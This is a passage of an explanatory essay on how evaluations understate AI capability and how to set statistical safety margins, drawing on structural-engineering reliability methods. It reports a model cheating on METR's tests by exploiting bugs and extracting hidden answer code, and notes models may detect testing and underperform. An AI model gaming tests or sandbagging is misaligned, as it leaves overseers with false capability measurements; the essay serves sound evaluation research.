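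In July, OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was lowering its model's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect. A minimal harness is reasonable for comparing companies, but a developer checking whether a model stays below its capability limit has to test it with at least the settings that customers get.

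A test can also understate a model's capability by giving it too small a computing budget. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this cap from 2.5 million to 50 million for its hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this raised the best models' time horizon (here, the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, more than the 1.77-doubling margin in the running example. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task that AISI reported for this suite took 12 hours. But an increase is plausible, because long tasks are the first to use up a fixed budget. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60 percent steeper, so a weak test can distort forecasts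 too.

Many attackers can afford such budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the first 10 million tokens.

More computing time raises scores a lot on some benchmarks and very little on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the computing budgets on several benchmarks well above their usual levels. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The gain was only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, and HealthBench, a medical test where the usual budget is small. The FrontierMath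 figure comes from 12 problems and varies a lot between models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The choice of harness had its largest effect, 28 points, on the harder tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before the runs, that stronger models would depend less on their harness. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. One harness also had different tools from the others, which may explain some of the difference.

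However, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that capable models often did worse at machine-learning engineering with search trees, separate planners or teams of agents than in a plain coding session. This is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which rose when the harness stopped discarding the model's memory, rather than when it added an elaborate structure. An evaluator should probably remove handicaps like discarded memory before adding structure.

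### Improvements after the test

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much people gain by improving a finished model. They called these improvements post-training enhancements and expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score only with the enhancement, and a plain model would need compute C′ to reach it, then

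compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

A model may be more capable than its test results show because techniques applied after training can improve its performance. "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys these techniques and finds that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned checker picked the best. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The paper suggests a safety buffer, in which a developer adds protections before tests show the level of capability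 that worries it.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well. One set of estimates included a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some values in that set implausibly high.

Two years later, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. Its central estimate was a gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement.

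Developers now build many of the techniques from 2023 into their models, so adding those gains to a 2026 test result would count them twice. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* suggests that training as a coding agent replaces much of what a harness used to supply. But new sources of improvement have appeared. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a weaker model's score rose by 0.17 when it wrote its own harness and by 0.31 when stronger models wrote one for it. A model that passes its tests this year could therefore improve next year because a newer model writes a better harness for it. Falling prices have a similar effect because more users can afford larger token budgets.

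### Test tasks and real use

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a standard set of security questions correctly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the model will do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. An attacker can choose the target and the method, and may try an approach the evaluators never considered.

A model's measured capability also depends on how evaluators turn its results into a single level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, proposes setting the level at the difficulty where the success rate crosses a preset value, such as 10 percent. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, a 10 percent chance each time gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success. A level based on 80 percent success would greatly understate the risk from this attacker,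 although it may suit an attacker who gets only one try.

A test can also have too few hard tasks to show a model's limits. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite even with 2.5 million tokens, so their results provide little evidence of how much harder a task they could complete.

A model that detects that it is being tested may perform worse than it could, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its test results are then weaker evidence of what it will do after release.

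### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes evaluators can't agree on what the model did in the test. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

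| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The second estimate is 2.7 doublings above the first, and the third at least 4.6. METR considers none of them robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

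Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model's capability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overestimates its software engineering ability, but finding and extracting hidden files is itself a relevant skill for a developer worried about hacking. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so part of the uncertainty comes from elicitation.

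### How the errors add up

The total prediction error, e, is the sum of three parts:

e = f + g + u

Here f is the forecast error, the test result minus the prediction. The elicitation gap, g, is what the model could do at the time of the test minus the test result. Later improvement, u, is what the model can do later minus what it could do at the time of the test. In this sum, g also includes the effects of unrealistic tasks and of models detecting that they are being tested, so it can be negative.

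The biases simply add. If the parts vary independently, so do the variances:

σ² = σ_f² + σ_g² + σ_u²

If they are correlated, each pair contributes another term:

σ² = σ_f² + σ_g² + σ_u² + 2ρ_fg σ_f σ_g + 2ρ_fu σ_f σ_u + 2ρ_gu σ_g σ_u

where ρ_fg is the correlation between f and g, and so on.

The five errors in the running example measure only f, with a bias of 0.6 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.38. Suppose that g has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and u a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. These values are invented, but modest next to AISI's 2.8 doublings. The total bias is then 1.9 doublings. If we treat all these values as exact and the total error as normal, a target of 1 in 1,000 requires the following margins:

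| Correlations | Total standard deviation | Margin (doublings) | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 1.05 | 5.1 | 35 |
| −0.5 between f and g only | 0.60 | 3.8 | 14 |

Without correlation, a developer with safeguards good enough for 16-hour tasks could rely on them only for a model with a predicted task length of at most about 52 minutes. With the forecast error alone, the limit was 4.7 hours.

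The correlation between f and g could be positive or negative. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a model that turns out stronger than forecast may also have a larger elicitation gap. But an error in the test result moves f and g in opposite directions. If a poor harness lowers the result by half a doubling, f falls by half a doubling, g rises by the same amount, and e stays the same. A developer that tests badly can therefore record many small forecast errors even though its model is far more capable than predicted.

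After testing the finished model, the developer can measure the margin from the test result, so the margin no longer has to cover f. With the same invented values and no correlation, the developer would still need a margin of 3.3 doublings to cover g and u.

### More questions leave the gap unchanged

Evaluators often reduce uncertainty by adding test questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

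√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model might score 60 percent with the evaluator's harness and 80 percent with a better one. Increasing the test from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 0.5. But the typical distance between the measured score and 80 percent only falls from 20.6 points to 20.0, because the evaluator's harness lowers the score by 20 points however many questions there are. The larger test may even do harm if someone mistakes its small standard error for the total uncertainty.

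METR's results show the same problem, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours around its usual estimate excludes both of the other estimates. To learn about the elicitation gap, an evaluator has to vary the harness, the budget and the people doing the elicitation.

### When benchmarks overstate capability

Benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions or answers were in its training data, it may reproduce solutions that it couldn't work out. Epoch AI names this contamination as a possible flaw in its own data. It adds that benchmarks tend to use closed-ended tasks with easily checked answers, the kind reasoning models do best on. ARC Prize warns that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

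Scoring can also be lenient. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and generally counted the task as solved if any was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. When they gave no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

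Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can overstate what a model can do in practice, depending on the risk. A patient who gets several different answers from a model usually can't tell which is right. Someone breaking into a server finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so allowing many attempts with feedback is fairly realistic for hacking.

### Finding out which error dominates

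A developer can start by raising the token budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a tenfold increase:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is considered weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. If a score rises from 60.0 to 60.6 percent between 25 and 50 million tokens, it is growing by about 2 points per tenfold increase, and the test has probably stopped too early. All ten models were still improving at the token cap on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but all six models tested on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual budget. A flat curve means that a larger budget would not raise the score, but a different harness still might.

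The developer can next ask a second team to try to get better results from the same model. A large rise in scores would show that the first team had left a wide elicitation gap. To check for contamination, the developer can test the model on unpublished tasks of the same difficulty, on which a contaminated model should do noticeably worse. To estimate later improvement, the developer can retest its older models each year with current tools and record how much their scores have risen.

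The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that tests underestimate models' hacking ability. Computing time is cheap, attackers get quick feedback, and scores keep rising. Biological risks are harder to judge. AISI suspects that extra computing time helps less where feedback is slow or missing, as it often is in laboratory work, but it has tested how token needs grow with task length only in hacking and software engineering. A model could do well on written biology questions but be little help to a novice in the laboratory, or it could help in ways the questions don't cover. Trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would give more direct evidence than another set of questions.

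## Calculating a margin when bias and variance are both uncertain

The formula m = b + βσ gives the right margin only if b and σ are the true bias and standard deviation of the prediction errors. A developer with five past errors can only estimate them. In the running example, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.38 doublings, and forecasting five other models by the same method would have produced different ones. If the errors are normal, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.23 to 1.09 doublings. At the upper end, a margin of 1.77 doublings, meant to fail once in a thousand deployments, would fail about once in seven.

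JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling* tells structural engineers to include this statistical uncertainty whenever they base a design decision on a small sample. To include it, a developer needs the predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution of the next error given past errors, instead of the distribution given b and σ. The margins below cover only the forecast error, so a developer still has to add allowances for the elicitation gap and later improvement.

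### From five errors to a predictive distribution

Let b̂ be the average of n past errors and s their standard deviation, while b and σ stand for the unknown true values. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes what the developer believes about b and σ before it looks at the record. A developer that wants to assume very little can use

p(b, σ²) ∝ 1/σ²

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This prior gives every value of b the same weight. It also gives a σ between 0.1 and 0.2 the same weight as a σ between 1 and 2. For independent normal errors, the probability of the observed record is proportional to

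σ⁻ⁿ exp(−[(n − 1)s² + n(b − b̂)²] / 2σ²)

Multiplying the two expressions gives the posterior, the distribution of b and σ once the record is in.

For any fixed σ, the posterior for b is normal, with mean b̂ and variance σ²/n. The next error scatters around b with variance σ², so its distance from b̂ has variance σ² + σ²/n, or σ²(1 + 1/n). But σ is unknown too, and in the posterior the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Averaging over all values of σ turns the normal curve into a Student t distribution, which looks similar in the middle and has heavier tails:

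(e − b̂) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom

The margin is therefore

m = b̂ + t × s√(1 + 1/n)

where t is the value that a Student t variable exceeds with the accepted failure probability.

JCSS's *General Principles* gives the same formula for material properties such as concrete strength. Its prior has four adjustable values, which represent the results of imaginary earlier tests, and setting the number of those tests to zero gives the prior above. According to *Influence of prior information on the assessment of concrete strength*, the European design standard EN 1990 also uses a Bayesian procedure with a vague prior to estimate concrete strength from a few samples. Engineers call this procedure the prediction method. Pajari and Makkonen's *Estimating quantiles in acceptance criteria for structural components* recommends a prediction method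 for quality control, partly because it eliminates subjective limit values.

For the running example, s√(1 + 1/n) is 0.38 × √1.2, or 0.4163 doublings. With four degrees of freedom and a target of 0.1 percent, t is 7.173, so the margin is 0.6 + 7.173 × 0.4163 = 3.59 doublings. The last column of the table assumes a record of twenty errors with the same average and spread.

| Accepted failure probability | b and σ treated as exact | Five past errors | Twenty past errors |
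|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.49 doublings (factor 2.8) | 2.16 (factor 4.5) | 1.59 (factor 3.0) |
| 0.1% | 1.77 (factor 3.4) | 3.59 (factor 12) | 1.99 (factor 4.0) |
| 0.01% | 2.01 (factor 4.0) | 6.03 (factor 65) | 2.39 (factor 5.2) |

If safeguards are good enough for 16-hour tasks, the predictive margin lowers the longest predicted task length the developer can accept from 4.7 hours to 80 minutes for the 0.1 percent target. For the 0.01 percent target, the limit is about 15 minutes.

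The predictive margin also has a frequency interpretation that doesn't depend on accepting the prior. If many developers each had five independent normal errors and set their margins this way, one in a thousand would have a next model above the limit, whatever their values of b and σ. If they used the exact-value formula instead, far more than one in a thousand would fail. In the example, a margin of 1.77 doublings has a 2.4 percent chance of failure under the predictive distribution, 24 times the target.

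Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation, σ. If the developer knew that σ was exactly 0.38 and had to estimate only the bias, JCSS's formula would replace t with the normal value of 3.09, and the margin would be 1.89 doublings. That is only 0.12 doublings more than the margin calculated by treating both estimates as exact. Accounting for uncertainty about σ adds another 1.70 doublings.

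### Why strict targets suffer most

Ignoring uncertainty about σ can make a margin too small, especially when the target failure probability is low. As a simplified example, suppose that b is 0.6 and that σ has a 90 percent chance of being 0.38 and a 10 percent chance of being 0.76. A developer that assumes σ is 0.38 and aims for a 1 percent failure probability sets a margin of 1.49 doublings, which actually fails about 2 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, aiming for 0.1 percent results in 0.7 percent, and aiming for 0.01 percent results in 0.33 percent, which is 33 times the target. About 97 percent of that 0.33 percent comes from the unlikely case in which σ is 0.76.

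The same thing happens with the t distribution, except that σ can take any value. Far from the centre, the tail probability of a t distribution with four degrees of freedom falls with the fourth power of distance, so each tenfold cut in the accepted probability multiplies the distance between b̂ and the limit by about 1.8. With nineteen degrees of freedom, the multiplier far from the centre is only about 1.13. The normal tail shrinks much faster, so each tenfold cut adds less to the margin than the last.

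Strict targets therefore require very large margins when the record of past errors is small. With three past errors and the same spread, the margin for a 0.1 percent target would be 10.4 doublings, a factor of more than a thousand in task length. With ten errors, it would be 2.31 doublings. Increasing the record from three errors to ten reduces the margin far more than increasing it from ten to a hundred would.

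A developer can also use errors from another capability to help estimate the scatter. Suppose it has applied the same forecasting method to a different capability and recorded eleven errors, also with a standard deviation of 0.38. Those errors have ten degrees of freedom, which JCSS's updating formulas add to the four degrees of freedom in the example. The value of t for 0.1 percent falls from 7.17 to 3.79, and the margin falls from 3.59 to 2.18 doublings. Concrete engineers can readily do this because the literature contains extensive test results. For an AI developer, the reduction depends on the method's errors having the same scatter for both capabilities, which may be hard to defend if one is software engineering and the other is biology.

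### The model-uncertainty factor in structural codes

Structural engineers account for prediction errors by including a random quantity, θ, in their calculations. JCSS's *Model Uncertainties* defines a structure's real response as the calculated response either multiplied by θ or added to it. The quantity θ covers random effects that the model leaves out and simplifications in the mathematics. Ideally, engineers estimate it from representative laboratory tests and measurements on real structures.

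The prediction error e is the additive kind of θ when capability is in doublings. For task length in hours it becomes a multiplier:

actual task length = θ × predicted task length, with θ = 2ᵉ

If the example's estimates were exact, θ would have a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 and a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 27 percent. *Uncertainty in shear resistance of reinforced concrete beams with stirrups* (Krejsa, Holický and Sýkora, 2014) also proposes a lognormal distribution for the resistance of concrete beams to shear, a sliding type of failure. The paper compares the formulas in two design codes, and the distribution's mean and coefficient of variation depend on which formula the engineer uses. Likewise, an AI developer that switches from a trend line to a scaling law needs a new estimate of θ.

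The tests have to match the failure that the model predicts. Sykora advises engineers studying a shear model to exclude beams that failed in bending, and to account for the accuracy of the tests. An AI developer would similarly exclude a forecast error caused by a software defect that interrupted the test runs. The developer should write the exclusion rule before it sees the errors, since it could otherwise find a reason to drop the largest one.

 

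In the running example, dropping the error of 1.1 would raise the margin for a 0.1 percent target from 3.59 to about 3.9 doublings, because losing a degree of freedom increases the margin more than the smaller spread reduces it. At a 1 percent target, dropping it would lower the margin from 2.16 to 1.99, so doing so is tempting mainly when the target is loose.

JCSS warns that a small number of measurements can leave large statistical uncertainty in θ, and recommends Bayesian regression for such cases. Engineers often have no consistent set of tests and choose the mean and scatter of θ by judgement. AI developers without a record are in the same position, and they shouldn't treat a judged value of 0.38 doublings as if it were measured.

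### Averaging, bounding or reporting a range

The predictive margin averages over the possible values of b and σ. A developer could instead choose a margin that is probably large enough for the true b and σ, or publish the whole range of failure probabilities and leave the judgement to whoever approves the deployment.

A margin that is probably large enough is called a tolerance limit. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure probability is no higher than the target, the developer sets

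m = b̂ + ks

and picks k so that this margin is at least b + zσ in 95 percent of cases, where z is the normal value for the target (3.09 for 0.1 percent). The number k comes from a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality z√n. Its 95th percentile, divided by √n, is k. With five errors, k is 5.74, 7.50 and 8.97 for the three targets below.

| Accepted failure probability | Averaging over b and σ | 95% tolerance limit |
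|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.16 doublings | 2.78 |
| 0.1% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| 0.01% | 6.03 | 4.01 |

At strict targets, a high-confidence bound is less cautious than averaging. The 95 percent limit allows the true failure probability to miss the target by any amount in 5 percent of cases, while averaging takes the size of those misses into account. At the 0.01 percent target, the margin of 4.01 doublings has an average failure probability of 0.06 percent, six times the target. The developer could demand 99 percent confidence, which raises the 0.1 percent margin to 5.03 doublings, but it would then have to justify a confidence level as well as a target. With twenty errors, the 95 percent limit for 0.1 percent is about 2.2 doublings, again above the predictive margin of 1.99.

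Reporting a range shows how uncertain the failure probability is. In the running example, with a margin of 1.77 doublings, the central 90 percent range for the true failure probability runs from about 1 in 2 million to 13 percent. The median is roughly 0.2 percent, and the average is much higher, at 2.4 percent, because the worst cases dominate it. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* points out that the reliability index tends to have a more symmetrical distribution than the failure probability, so the range is easier to read as an index, from about 1.1 to 4.9.

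Li and colleagues tried these approaches on their example of a resistance of 50 against a load of 20, where exact parameters gave a failure probability of 0.27 percent. When they let both means and both standard deviations vary within fixed intervals of 10 to 25 percent either way, the failure probability lay between 0.005 and 2.8 percent. When they gave each parameter a probability distribution with a coefficient of variation of 20 percent, the average failure probability was 2.2 percent, eight times the result with exact parameters. They consider a range of several orders of magnitude too wide to be meaningful, and they warn that designing for the upper bound alone can be overly conservative.

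The case for averaging is that a decision needs one number. Köhler describes engineering decisions as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, given chance variation and lack of knowledge together. If utility depends only on whether the model exceeds the limit, calculating its expected value requires only the average failure probability. JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* claims that carefully derived probabilities of this kind will be correct on average over many decisions, provided that the intuitive part is not systematically too optimistic or pessimistic.

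It helps to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate because they call for different responses. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen find the distinction useful because it identifies which uncertainties a modeller could reduce. In the example, the difference between 3.59 and 1.77 doublings comes from having only five errors, and a longer record would remove most of it. Only a better forecasting method would reduce the remaining 1.77 doublings. Someone who sees only the figure of 3.59 can't tell whether to spend money on more data or on better forecasts.

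Engineers who assess earthquake risk keep random variation separate from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge when they report to users. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method for seismic hazard analysis that requires analysts to display the full uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes calculating the probability of a particular failure frequency given what the engineer knows. This measure is closer to the tolerance limit, and the paper applies it to the swaying of a tall building in the wind. But *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) cautions that separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a simulation can lead people to misinterpret the upper and lower bounds.

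Averaging is the better default for setting the margin because it needs no arbitrary confidence level and gives proper weight to the possibility that the scatter is much wider than it looks. The report to the decision-maker should also include the range. A board that sees the range alongside "0.1 percent on average, from five past errors" has a reason to fund more error measurements.

### Normal errors and independent errors

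The t distribution allows for an unknown standard deviation, but it still assumes that the errors are normal. Measuring capability in doublings helps a little, because doublings are a logarithmic scale and JCSS applies the same formula to the logarithms of lognormal quantities, but it doesn't make the errors normal. JCSS concedes that results can be very sensitive to the type of distribution, and that reducing uncertainty about the type takes an unrealistic amount of data. It therefore standardises the distributions so that engineers at least make the same assumption.

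Five errors can't distinguish a normal distribution from one with a long upper tail. For a rigorous bound, a developer could use the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a known mean and standard deviation:

probability that e ≥ b + kσ is at most 1/(1 + k²)

For a target of 0.1 percent, k is 31.6. Even if 0.6 and 0.38 were exact, the margin would be 12.6 doublings, a factor of about 6,000. Nobody could deploy anything useful with that margin, so strict targets require some assumption about the distribution's shape. The t formula doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

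Independence between the forecast errors may matter more. JCSS defines a lot as material from one producer, made in a short period with no obvious change in production. Items from one lot resemble each other, so an engineer who tests ten specimens from a single batch of concrete learns little about the next batch. Models trained with the same recipe are rather like a lot. If the recipe makes all five models slightly stronger than forecast, every error includes that shift, and the spread between the errors doesn't show it.

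Suppose the correlation between errors within one generation of models is ρ. The predictive margin is still correct for another model of the same generation, since that model shares the common part. For the first model of a new generation, the scale changes from s√(1 + 1/n) to

s√[(1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / (1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.5 and five errors, the scale rises from 0.42 to 0.68 doublings, and the 0.1 percent margin rises from 3.59 to 5.48. A developer can't estimate ρ from a single generation, so it has to assume a value or collect errors across several changes in training method. A wrong forecast is also most likely to matter when the training method is new.

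Errors can also drift from one model to the next. JCSS assumes that producers notice a trend and correct it with little delay, but an AI developer may not see one until it has several more models. The developer can allow for a straight-line trend with JCSS's regression formula, which uses n − 2 degrees of freedom and gives more uncertain predictions further from the data. If the five errors in the example are in chronological order, the fitted trend rises by only 0.06 doublings per model, yet the 0.1 percent margin for the sixth model becomes 7.1 doublings. The forecast bias accounts for only 0.78 of that, and the rest comes from estimating a slope as well from the same five errors. Unless there is a reason to expect drift, such as a known change in the pace of progress, fitting a trend to so short a record probably does more harm than good.

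### Taking credit for a favourable bias

Now reverse the signs in the record, so that every model turned out weaker than predicted. The average error is −0.6 doublings and the standard deviation is still 0.38. For a 0.1 percent target, the formula gives a margin of −0.6 + 2.99 = 2.39 doublings. For a 10 percent target it gives 0.04, practically no margin at all. A developer could refuse this credit and use

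m = max(b̂, 0) + t × s√(1 + 1/n)

which keeps the margin for 0.1 percent at 2.99 doublings. With safeguards good enough for 16-hour tasks, the developer could then rely on them up to a predicted task length of 2 hours instead of 3.

Past forecasts that appear too high do not justify a smaller margin, mainly because weak testing produces the same record. If tests miss some of a model's capability, even accurate forecasts look too high. Subtracting this apparent bias would shrink the margin most for the developer with the worst tests. The bias may also come from cautious forecasters, who could stop being cautious once they learn that the calculation subtracts their caution. Chance is a weaker reason to keep the margin unchanged, because the t formula already allows for a small sample.

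Ignoring negative values of b̂ adds little to the margin when there is no real bias. With five errors and a standard deviation of 0.38, b̂ is negative half the time by chance, and ignoring those values adds an average of 0.07 doublings. If the bias really is −0.6, ignoring it adds the full 0.6 doublings, and the failure probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

That last figure also raises an objection, because the developer reports 0.1 percent when its own record implies 0.05, and readers of the report cannot see the difference. Structural engineers have had the same problem. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) describes how standards committees adjusted coefficients in some design formulas, including one for shear, to bring their reliability into line with others. The designs may still be safe, but Slobbe finds that such adjustments add to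 the confusion about which uncertainties the formulas cover. US engineers who calibrate load and resistance factors use the ratio of measured to predicted values, which the National Academies call the bias and which can be above or below 1.

Hidden caution also adds up. A forecaster may round up, an evaluator may add a buffer, and a committee may refuse the credit, each without knowing about the others. When the combined margin blocks a useful model, the developer can't tell which part is safe to remove and may remove a part it needed.

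The developer can meet both concerns by withholding the credit openly. It can record an estimated bias of −0.6 doublings, a withheld credit of 0.6 and an allowance for uncertainty of 2.99, which add up to the same margin. It can then ask a second team to retest the older models with better tools. If the models' results rise by about 0.6 doublings, the favourable bias came from weak tests and there was no credit to give. If the results barely change, the developer has some reason to release part of the credit, at least for the next model built with the same recipe.

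## Revising the margin as forecasts are checked against results

When a developer with a margin of 3.59 doublings tests its sixth model, it learns how far the forecast missed and can use Bayes' rule to revise the margin. The posterior from the first five errors becomes the prior. The developer multiplies this prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the new error given a particular bias and standard deviation. The result serves as the prior for the seventh model.

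### The updating rules

If errors are normal, the likelihood of a new error e is

p(e | b, σ²) = exp[−(e − b)² / 2σ²] / √(2πσ²)

A normal-inverse-gamma prior keeps the algebra simple because the posterior has the same form. *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) derives the update rules in several notations. In the one used here, the variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and scale S/2. Given σ², the bias b follows a normal distribution with mean b̂ and variance σ²/κ.

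Here b̂ is the current best estimate of the bias, and κ is the number of errors' worth of evidence behind it. S is a sum of squared deviations and ν its degrees of freedom, so S/ν estimates the variance. A new error changes all four:

κ′ = κ + 1

ν′ = ν + 1

b̂′ = (κb̂ + e) / (κ + 1)

S′ = S + (e − b̂)² × κ/(κ + 1)

The predictive t margin then comes from the updated values:

m = b̂ + t × √[(S/ν)(1 + 1/κ)]

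The developer can enter errors in any order, one at a time or all at once, and get the same answer. With the prior used so far, the five errors in the running example give b̂ = 0.6, κ = 5, ν = 4 and S = 0.58.

### What a sixth error changes

Suppose the sixth model misses its forecast by 0.6 doublings, exactly the average so far, or by 1.8, far more than any earlier model. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the rules give:

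| | Five errors | Sixth error is 0.6 | Sixth error is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated bias b̂ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sum of squares S | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.78 |
| Degrees of freedom ν | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Value of t | 7.173 | 5.893 | 5.893 |
| Margin (doublings) | 3.59 | 2.77 | 4.60 |

An error of 0.6 leaves the bias unchanged and cuts the margin by 0.82 doublings. About two thirds of the cut comes from the extra degree of freedom, which lowers t. The rest comes from a smaller estimate of scatter, since the same sum of squares is now spread over one more error. If the safeguards are good enough for 16-hour tasks, the longest predicted task length the developer can accept rises from 80 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes.

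An error of 1.8 raises the estimated bias by 0.2 and the standard deviation by more than half. The lower t partly offsets these increases, so the margin is 4.60 instead of the 5.42 it would have been if t had stayed at 7.173. The limit on predicted task length falls to 40 minutes.

Under the predictive distribution, an error of at least 1.8 had a probability of 2.2 percent. A developer that had treated b = 0.6 and σ = 0.38 as exact would have calculated a probability of 0.08 percent, and might have looked for a mistake in the test instead of revising its margin.

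A model that turns out weaker than predicted can also raise the margin. If the sixth error is −0.6, the bias estimate falls to 0.4, but S rises to 1.78, just as it does for an error of 1.8, and the margin becomes 4.20. Here, any sixth error between about −0.27 and 1.32 lowers the margin, and any error outside that range raises it. The margin can rise after an overprediction because a forecasting method that can miss by that much in one direction can presumably do so in the other.

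### When the prior does most of the work

The prior used so far, proportional to 1/σ², is meant to add very little information. Murphy mentions an argument for an alternative, proportional to 1/σ³, which is also meant to be uninformative. Switching to it adds one degree of freedom, and with five errors that alone reduces the margin from 3.59 to 2.80 doublings.

Informative priors can differ more. Suppose two developers both expect no bias and give that belief the weight of two errors. One expects a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and the other expects 0.8, and both give this estimate ten degrees of freedom. They then see the same errors. The last column assumes twenty errors with the same average and spread as the five.

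| Prior | No errors yet | Five errors | Twenty errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/σ² | none | 3.59 | 1.99 |
| Proportional to 1/σ³ | none | 2.80 | 1.95 |
| Expects scatter of 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| Expects scatter of 0.8 | 4.06 | 3.25 | 2.53 |

After five errors, the two developers with firm views are still 1.4 doublings apart, a factor of 2.6 in task length. After twenty, they are 0.7 doublings apart. The estimates from the two vague priors are nearly the same by then, so most of the remaining gap comes from how firmly the developers held their views. Murphy warns that when fitting a Gaussian, the plausible range for the mean and variance can stay wide even with a moderate amount of data.

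Informative priors understated uncertainty in at least one small-sample test. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used language models to suggest priors for regression problems and compared them with alternatives. With twenty data points, intervals meant to contain 90 percent of new outcomes contained 88.9 percent under a weak prior and as few as 82.5 percent under another method. A developer may have good reasons to use an informative prior, but it should also publish the margin under a weak one, so readers can see how much of the reduction in the margin comes from opinion.

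### Borrowing errors from other tasks and developers

Five errors on software tasks are few, but the developer may also have errors from biology or hacking forecasts, and other developers have theirs. Throwing them all into one record assumes that every group has the same bias. Ignoring them wastes whatever the groups have in common. A hierarchical model is a compromise, in which each group j has its own bias b_j, and these biases scatter around a common mean B with standard deviation τ:

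b_j follows a normal distribution with mean B and variance τ²

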